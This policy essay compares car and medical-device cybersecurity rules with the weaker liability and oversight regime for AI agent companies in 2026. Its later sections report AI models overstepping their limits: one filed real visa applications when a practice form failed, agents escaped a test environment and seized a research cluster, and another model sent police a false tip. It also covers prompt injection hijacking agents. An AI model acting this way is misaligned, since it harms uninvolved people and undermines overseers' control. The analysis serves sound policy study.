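Congress passed the US rule, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in December 2022, and it took effect 90 days later. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* and applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA explains how to meet the requirement in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (current version 3 February 2026). It interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port or an implant with a magnetic link to its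 programmer. The defibrillator that Halperin's team attacked in 2008 would probably count as a cyber device.

The car rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). EU law made it compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all newly registered cars from July 2024. An approval authority must approve each type of car and certify that the carmaker has a proper system for managing security risks from development until the last car of a type is off the road. The certificate is valid for at most three years. Many carmakers organise this work according to the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the standard as closely matching R155.

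| | Connected medical devices in the US | Cars under R155 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | The FDA recommends a threat model of the device and everything it connects to | The maker must assess every threat on a fixed list, plus any others that matter |
| Flaw reports | The maker must have a plan for finding and handling flaws after sale, including coordinated disclosure | The maker must monitor for flaws and attacks and report to the authority at least once a year; its requirements don't mention coordinated disclosure |
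| Updates | On a regular, justified cycle for known unacceptable flaws; as soon as possible for critical ones | The maker must mitigate flaws "within a reasonable timeframe"; a companion rule, R156, covers software updates |
| Suppliers' software | The maker must give the FDA a list of the device's software components | The maker must identify and manage risks from suppliers |
| If the maker falls short | The FDA can refuse to let the device onto the market | The authority must refuse approval, and can withdraw it later |

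Neither rule sets a fixed deadline for repairs, and the FDA expects makers to justify their own schedules. A connected thermometer can wait longer for updates than a surgical robot, though the FDA adds that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other equipment in the hospital.

The FDA recommends threat modelling, but the US statute doesn't mention it, and a maker can use another method that meets the law. The FDA wants the model to state its assumptions and to cover risks that arise in the supply chain, during updates, and when the hospital disposes of the device. The agency suggests that makers assume an attacker already controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or repeat messages on it.

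The FDA also rejects the reasoning that Fiat Chrysler used about the Jeep. It holds that past incidents can't show how likely an attack is, so a maker should assess how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw. If a hired tester can exploit it before release, the FDA expects real attackers to find it easier as the device ages. Ordinary safety engineering, by contrast, gives a lot of weight to a long record without failures.

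The power to refuse a device matters most for products that resemble older ones. A US maker can get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That rule alone would let old weaknesses through indefinitely. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. It would ask for more data, and if the data were inadequate, it would probably decide that the new device isn't equivalent, even if the older one has the same gap. For the first few months, until 1 October 2023, the FDA would not immediately refuse a submission for missing security details, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

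R155 addresses the supplier problem from 2011 more directly than the US rule. The carmaker has to collect and verify information through its supply chain. If a supplier regards its design as a trade secret, the supplier or the carmaker still has to give the authority enough information, in confidence, to carry out its checks, so the authority may see details the carmaker hasn't. ISO/SAE 21434 adds a written agreement between carmaker and supplier about who does which part of the security work. These requirements make someone write down assumptions that suppliers used to leave unwritten, though they don't give the carmaker the source code.

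The US list of software components would help a maker quickly check whether its devices contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. It wouldn't necessarily have revealed the forgotten update function in the 2011 car's disc player, because the list doesn't show everything each component can do. *Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US*, a comparison of official guidance, rates the FDA's treatment of suppliers' software as more detailed than the EU's.

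If an authority withdraws a carmaker's certificate, it can also reopen the approval of every type of car that depended on it. EU law separately allows the European Commission to fine a carmaker up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, so a fine for 10,000 cars could in principle reach €300 million.

### Did the rules work?

There is much better evidence that the rules changed what makers sell and file than that they made products harder to attack.

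Carmakers stopped selling some models in Europe. In July 2024 the market research company S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that press reports had linked to R155 and confirmed the link for five: Porsche's Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and Audi's R8 and TT. Volkswagen also dropped its small up! and its T6.1 Transporter van. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said keeping them would have required "a completely new electronics architecture", according to Cyber Daily. Neither is among S&P's five, so R155 may have been one of several reasons for dropping them.

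The petrol Macan is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported that Porsche stopped selling the car in the EU but kept selling it in Britain. Porsche gave the EU law that makes R155 compulsory as the main reason and said it would not convert the car to comply. Since the car was the same in both markets, the rule almost certainly made the difference. The approval requirement has real force, because a company gave up sales over it. But the withdrawal did little for security on the road, because Europeans who had already bought a Macan kept theirs and buyers elsewhere could still order one.

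Cars that stayed on sale would be better evidence. S&P expected carmakers to pay for upgrading older designs that sell in large numbers, and estimated that the cost could easily exceed $1 million even for a small car with few features. A tester could attack both an upgraded car and its predecessor to find out whether the upgraded one resists attack better.

FDA filings give some evidence about medical devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries that makers of devices with machine learning submitted to the FDA. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, when the FDA issued its first final guidance on security before sale, and mentions have become more common since. The timing is consistent with the guidance having had an effect, even though it was only a recommendation and section 524B was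 more than eight years away. The summaries are short, however, and a maker could have assessed security without mentioning it, or mentioned it because reviewers had started to ask.

Refusals would be the most direct sign that the FDA uses its power, but its guidance gives only a hypothetical example, the alarm software, and doesn't count real refusals. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because few refusals could mean that devices are good, that reviewers are lenient, or that makers with weak devices never apply.

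Recall counts have a similar problem. Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, reviewed 1,845 recalls from before the current rules. Of these, 605 involved products containing computers, but only 31 involved products capable of wireless communication. Any later count of security recalls would probably be higher simply because more devices now have radios. A rise could also mean that makers have begun to look for flaws, which is what the rules are for. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* covers every security warning on the FDA's website from June 2013 to January 2025, but warnings, like recalls, exist only for flaws that somebody found and reported.

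Makers' channels for receiving reports are easier to check. Section 524B requires medical device makers to plan for coordinated disclosure, so an outsider should be able to find a contact. Plug-in car dongles fall outside such rules. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) cites a study of 77 dongles on the US market whose researchers found no contact for the makers of 30. Dongle makers are often small companies, which may partly explain the missing contacts.

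The trend in car testing doesn't show whether R155 made carmakers act either. IOActive reported a fall in critical flaws in tests from 2016 and 2017, years before R155 applied to anyone. It later reported a rise in overall risk, but that data ends in 2022, when the rule had only just begun to cover new vehicle types.

None of this evidence has a proper comparison group. The rules arrived after several public scandals, while cars and implants were becoming more connected and testers were getting better, so any of these could have caused a change over time. A researcher could compare car types approved just before July 2022 with those approved just after, but carmakers knew the date in advance and could have hurried weaker designs through. A researcher could also test the same model as sold in Europe and in the United States, where no statute covers vehicle security. If a carmaker builds one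 version for both markets, though, American buyers also benefit from the European rule and the comparison shows no difference.

### Compliance on paper

Under R155, an approval authority does much of its work by reading documents. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes the approach as audit-based, with interviews of the people involved. The authority must also test a sample vehicle, but it concentrates on the risks that the maker rated as high. If the maker wrongly rates a risk as low, it is less likely that anyone will test it.

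Bitsikas and colleagues give this criticism some support. They matched each weakness they found in Tesla's phone connection to a requirement of R155 or its companion rule on updates, so the rules already covered these kinds of problem. That doesn't necessarily mean an authority made a mistake. The attacks needed equipment close to the car and careful control of its radio power, and a reasonable assessor might have accepted that risk.

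The same study shows why outsiders can't easily check the paperwork for other brands. The team looked at cars from BMW, Volvo, Toyota, Mercedes, Lexus, Ford and Hyundai, but these have factory-fitted phone subscriptions that a researcher can't replace or inspect. Tesla's flaws came to light partly because its cars were easier to examine, so they don't show that Tesla's security is worse.

Paperwork still has some value. A company that has to name who handles flaw reports has to appoint somebody, and GM in 2010 apparently had nobody suited to the job. Written records also make it harder to forget a warning. Under R155, a carmaker that learned of an open port would have to explain in its yearly report whether its protections still worked, and the authority could demand a remedy. A dishonest carmaker could leave the port out of the report, but that would be riskier than Fiat Chrysler's decision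 in 2014 that it had nothing to report.

Approval authorities also check each other to some extent. Before an authority grants its first approval under a given method, it has to upload the method to a shared database, where other countries' authorities can comment. This should make it harder for a carmaker to seek out the most lenient authority.

### Old products and gaps between rules

Section 524B applies when a maker asks for permission to sell a device, so it doesn't directly protect patients who already have an implant. It covers an older design if the maker changes it in a way that needs a new submission, but a change that doesn't affect security, such as a new sterilisation method, needs much less documentation. The FDA also keeps its general power over the safety of devices it cleared earlier.

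R155 has easier terms for older car types. If a type got its first approval before July 2024 and the maker can show that it couldn't have developed the car under a certified system, the maker only has to show that it adequately considered security during development. It can also replace a listed protection that isn't technically feasible with another suitable one. The withdrawn Porsches suggest that these terms were still hard to meet. Cars registered before the deadline can stay on the road even if their type doesn't meet the terms.

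Newer gaps involve products outside the car itself, such as chargers, phone apps and plug-in trackers, which can all affect a vehicle. Many of these products fall under a different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required their makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, even in products already on the market.

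Medam sorted 75 such products by the rules that apply to them. Vehicle rules clearly covered 11 and the Cyber Resilience Act clearly covered 47, but three came under neither. A tracker sold only for motorcycles, for example, falls outside both because the Act excludes motorcycle equipment and R155 covers only whole vehicles.

The number could be much larger. A separate UN rule on electrical equipment allows makers to get dongles and dashcams approved as vehicle components. If eligibility for this approval is enough to make them components, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover them, and 25 of the 75 products fall outside both sets of rules. Medam thinks the legal texts can be read either way and reports both counts.

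There is also no general duty to pass on a warning. If the maker of a home charger learns of a flaw that endangers the cars it charges, no provision Medam reviewed obliges it to tell the carmaker. The only defined way for warnings to travel in both directions is through a contract, and a charger company may not have one with every carmaker whose cars use its chargers. The legal duties now stop where one company's code meets another's, which is where the flaws clustered in 2011.

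### Who can afford it

Compliance costs are hardest on low-volume makers, because most of the work is the same for a thousand cars as for a million. S&P thought it made "perfect sense" to withdraw models near the end of their life or sold in small numbers. The EU gave cars made in small series two more years, until July 2024 for new approvals and July 2026 for existing ones, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. The FDA expects less documentation for devices with less security risk and can exempt whole categories. In May 2026, a UN working group was discussing simpler handling of low-risk devices under R155, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

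Small suppliers have no R155 certificate of their own to show, because only a carmaker can obtain the approval. The agency also warns that security requirements may differ between carmakers, so a firm that sells one control unit to five carmakers could have to meet five sets of requirements.

Established carmakers also pay more than newcomers, because upgrading an old design costs more than building security into a new one. Hogg (2024) suggested in Fortune that Chinese brands could gain as older European models left the market. The cost of upgrading should shrink as carmakers retire old designs, since S&P expects newer, more centralised electronics to avoid most of the retrofitting. The costs of specialist staff and of monitoring cars for as long as anyone drives them won't shrink in the same way, and a small carmaker has fewer sales to spread them over.

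## Incentives and duties of AI agent companies

Carmakers need regulatory approval to sell a new type of car in Europe, and makers of connected implants need FDA approval to sell them in the United States. AI agent companies can launch without such approval and face objections afterwards. In the autumn of 2026, objections came quickly from banks, consumer regulators and governments whose systems agents had entered. Agent companies are therefore under pressure, but most of it comes after the damage is done, and often nobody has settled who should pay for that damage.

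### Who pays when an agent does harm

When an AI agent causes a loss, the user, the business that deployed the agent, the maker of a tool it used and the maker of the model could all be asked to pay. Contracts and bank policies settle much of the question of who pays before any court does, and they tend to leave the loss with the user.

On 13 October JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The same day its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, 2026). By the end of November Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

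US payment rules partly support the banks. They protect customers against unauthorised transfers, but generally don't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it. This rule fits hijacked agents badly, because the customer gave the agent the login but a stranger wrote the instruction.

The user could seek compensation from the company that sold the agent, but software sellers usually limit their liability by contract, often to what the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240, which is less than the $300 price difference on the television in OpenAI's example.

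When a business deploys an agent, its customers have a contract only with that business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, but the same reasoning would apply to the booking business whose agent cancels paid bookings. The owner would have to refund the customers and then try to recover some of the money from others. That could be difficult, because OpenClaw has no seller, a volunteer wrote the email extension, and the model's maker has probably capped its liability.

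Some victims of AI agents have no contract with any of the companies involved. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

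In these cases it was at least clear whom to blame, because Anthropic had made the model and was running it. The White House told the company to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and to any Americans it had harmed. If one of Anthropic's customers had been running the agent, the police would have had to pursue two companies, each of which could plausibly have blamed the other.

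### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government won't be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). But this policy will work only if the law supports such lawsuits, and experts doubt that US law covers agents that act on their own.

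The main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Anthropic didn't intend to file visa applications, and proving what a model intended wouldn't obviously help. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the victim has to show that the company was careless and that this caused a loss. The State Department processed none of the applications, so it perhaps lost only some staff time.

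Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Holding both liable would spare victims some of the argument about which was at fault, but it could be harsh on a small business that runs an agent built on a model it cannot inspect.

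### What Europe's new liability rules cover

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. According to ActuIA, a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The company can't use its terms of service to avoid this liability.

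The directive covers hosted agents because it includes software that people use over a network as well as software they install. It applies only to products that enter the market after 9 December. An agent launched in September would seem to be exempt at first, but a substantial later modification can count as a new product, and agents change often.

The main limit is the kind of damage. The directive covers injury, psychological harm, and the loss of property or data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover lost money, which is what agents with wallets are most likely to cost people. Applied to cases like those in the earlier sections, it would work roughly like this:

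| What the agent does | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Deletes a user's family photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Buys the wrong television | No, because the loss is only financial |
| Corrupts the booking business's database | No, because the data is professional |
| Leaks customers' records to a stranger | Probably not, because nothing was destroyed, though data protection law may help |
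| Deletes personal files while running as free, non-commercial software | Probably not, because such software is exempt |

Under the directive, a company sued over a prompt injection can't defend itself by arguing that nobody knows how to prevent one. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product came out, but prompt injection is well known in the industry. The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. The user's own carelessness can, so a person who had turned off all approvals might recover less. A court would still have to decide whether an agent that obeys one malicious email in a hundred is defective, which may depend on what the seller led people to expect.

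The directive also doesn't help the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into, or the State Department, because in both cases the companies were testing models internally. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Harm during testing is part of that debate. The parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules, and a Green member who favours them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

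### No approval before sale

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a company to submit a security case for a general-purpose agent and wait for a decision before release. China comes closest. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, but the process mostly addresses what a model tells people rather than what an agent does with a user's email account.

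The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. A personal agent that shops and sends email isn't on the list. Even for listed systems, those duties have been postponed until December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. It probably applies when Muse negotiates with a human on a user's behalf. Disclosure helps that person but doesn't make Muse harder to hijack.

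The makers of the most capable models have further duties, whatever the models are for. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society, and protect the models against theft and attack. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. A signatory sends the Commission a written safety framework and a report on each new model, but doesn't need permission to release the model.

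One part of the code deals with a problem that GM had in 2010, when nobody at the company seemed to be in charge of a report about a hackable car. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities:

- *risk oversight*, which means supervising how the company handles risk;
- *risk ownership*, which means managing the risks themselves;
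- *support and monitoring* for the people who manage them;
- *risk assurance*, which means checking independently that the process works.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles the management system that a carmaker must have certified under R155, except that the AI company doesn't need a certificate. The code is about society-wide risks, so a flaw that lets a malicious customer steal one small firm's records may never come up.

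### Who could order a recall

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission's power is the closest equivalent for agents to NHTSA's recall power, but it applies to the model, and many agent flaws are in the software around it.

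The US government has no recall law for AI. In June, however, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 after an export-control directive, which suggests the government can restrict models by other means. Export law is poorly suited to this purpose because it mainly concerns who may have a technology, not whether it is safe. A House bill introduced in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models directly, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

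Withdrawing a whole model is a much bigger step than most car recalls, which leave owners with a repaired car. A closer equivalent would be an order to disable one ability, such as sending email to new addresses, until the company has limited it properly. The maker of a hosted agent could comply in an afternoon, and users who don't need that ability would hardly notice.

### Duties to report

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials set up to oversee AI policy, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The officials called this "not optional" but didn't mention any penalty in their statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The group based the duty partly on a memorandum that the companies had signed, so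 it is unclear what would happen to a company that never signed, or that signed but didn't disclose an incident.

The task force held its first formal meeting six days later. It discussed no new laws or rules, and gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has also urged agencies to go easier on companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. European aviation has a close equivalent, in which those who report incidents are treated more leniently. The arrangement can work only if companies trust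 it, but Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also heads the agency that was sending them subpoenas that month.

In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning duty took effect on schedule, and most of the Act's other requirements follow in December 2027. Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the agent reaches the user. An installed program such as Claude Code looks like a product under the Act, while a service that people use only through a website generally doesn't. Dots are harder to classify. They run in OpenAI's cloud, but the Act also covers remote processing that an installed app needs to work, so the same dot may be covered when someone opens it in the ChatGPT phone app but not in a browser.

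The reporting duty also applies only when a malicious person exploits a flaw. If a customer's email hijacks an installed agent, that is arguably an actively exploited flaw. Read literally, the duty would then require vendors to report prompt injections almost continuously. An agent that breaks into a website on its own initiative wouldn't trigger the duty, because nobody attacked the product.

### The FTC's demands

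The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than any other US agency. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

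The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC can act against deceptive practices as well as unfair ones. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury to consumers that they couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The known incidents mostly hurt governments and website owners, who weren't the companies' customers. Deception looks easier to prove. If a company advertised its agents as safe while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could compare the two.

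The inquiry may not lead to a case. Even if the FTC wins one, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It typically gets an order that requires, for example, regular outside audits, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order. The inquiry could eventually put the two companies under the kind of supervision that carmakers got through R155, but that supervision would cover only those two companies and would start years after their agents went on sale.

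### What Anthropic's share price adds

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its executives, like St. Jude's, now have a share price to consider.

Anthropic's share price has been a poor measure of safety so far. It fell below the $83 offer price within a week, as Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and by 4 December it was about 45% above it. The security of Claude's agents did not change enough in two weeks to explain those swings. If a serious flaw had become public in the same fortnight, its effect on the price would have been very hard to see.

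Securities law probably matters more. Investors who lose money can sue if a company's filings misled them, and they don't have to show that an attacker hurt anyone. That removes one of the obstacles that kept liability weak for cars and implants. A short-seller can now bet against Anthropic and then publish a security flaw in its products, as Muddy Waters did with St. Jude Medical.

Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. This duty is weak for very large companies, because a harmful incident can be too small to matter to their investors. A billion-dollar loss would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value, and 20 unprocessed visa applications cost it far less than that.

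### What companies do unprompted

Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The administration may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Such a body could be useful, since the companies know their systems best. But it would also let them decide which flaws count, and vendors already exclude many flaws from their bug bounties.

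The published incident cases are a better sign, because they contain facts that embarrass the companies. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Forlini, and Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. But Anthropic discovered its incidents only in late September, more than four months after the application in May, and publishing incidents doesn't help much if a company looks for them late.

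Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September, addresses the behaviour behind several of these cases. It puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model that followed this would have stopped when the practice visa form didn't load. But Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Even then, outsiders will need test results to see whether the models follow the code.

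Meta is working with Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, on a standard called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission. Meta has a clear commercial motive, since Muse offers financial guidance through connected bank accounts. JPMorgan turns away agents that log in with a customer's password, so a company that wants its agent to deal with banks has to give them a reason to accept it.

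A bank can shut out an AI agent or set conditions on its access. Carmakers never faced this pressure, because nobody along the road could turn away a vulnerable Jeep. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but it required them to approve each trade and barred the assistants from making payments or withdrawing money. The bank enforces those limits on its own side, so they should hold even if someone hijacks the model. Relying on businesses to police agents has drawbacks, because banks have their own reasons to keep rivals away from their customers and small online shops have no staff for the job.

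### Are their reasons stronger than the carmakers'?

In 2010, GM could tell itself that no criminal had ever attacked a car this way. Agent companies arguably have less excuse, because criminals are already using agents to steal. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The criminals used their own agents, not hijacked ones, so the campaign shows that capable attackers exist but not how often they succeed against products like Dots.

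Agent makers also sell to businesses, which can ask hard questions before buying and go elsewhere if they dislike the answers. Customers' objections made Anthropic reverse its decision about Fable 5. Impala owners had no such influence, partly because they didn't know there was anything to object to. Fixes to a hosted agent also cost little to deliver. And the companies use their own agents, so they can be victims themselves, as OpenAI was when its agents gained control of one of its research clusters.

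The race to release gives companies a reason to cut testing short. Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots in the same month, and OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers while the FTC's inquiry was still running. A company that delays a release for another month of tests gives its rival an extra month on the market. The government isn't slowing companies down either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Fast updates let companies repair products quickly, but they also give companies less reason to finish products before release.

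Harm from an agent is also hard to trace. The owner of a hijacked car would at least know which car was involved. When an agent leaks a customer list, the business may not notice, and if it does, the cause could be the model, the extension, a setting or an email that someone has since deleted. The EU's new directive helps claimants somewhat, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons. American victims have to rely on ordinary lawsuits, which they can't bring until they know they have been harmed.

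Finally, agents have no regulator of their own. NHTSA had engineers who understood cars, and the FDA has reviewers who read threat models, but the FTC has to cover all consumer business, from subscription traps to privacy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of a plan to ban superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). An agency with technical staff is a fairly ordinary idea, and tying it to a far more contested ban probably doesn't help its chances.

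Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different victims. A flaw that annoys a large business customer will get attention within days, because the customer can leave. A flaw that mainly hurts outsiders, such as the police force that received the false tip or the people whose records the booking agent holds, does the agent's maker very little harm unless a journalist or a regulator pursues it. Carmakers had a milder form of the same problem, because a hacked Jeep would have endangered its owner as well as other drivers.
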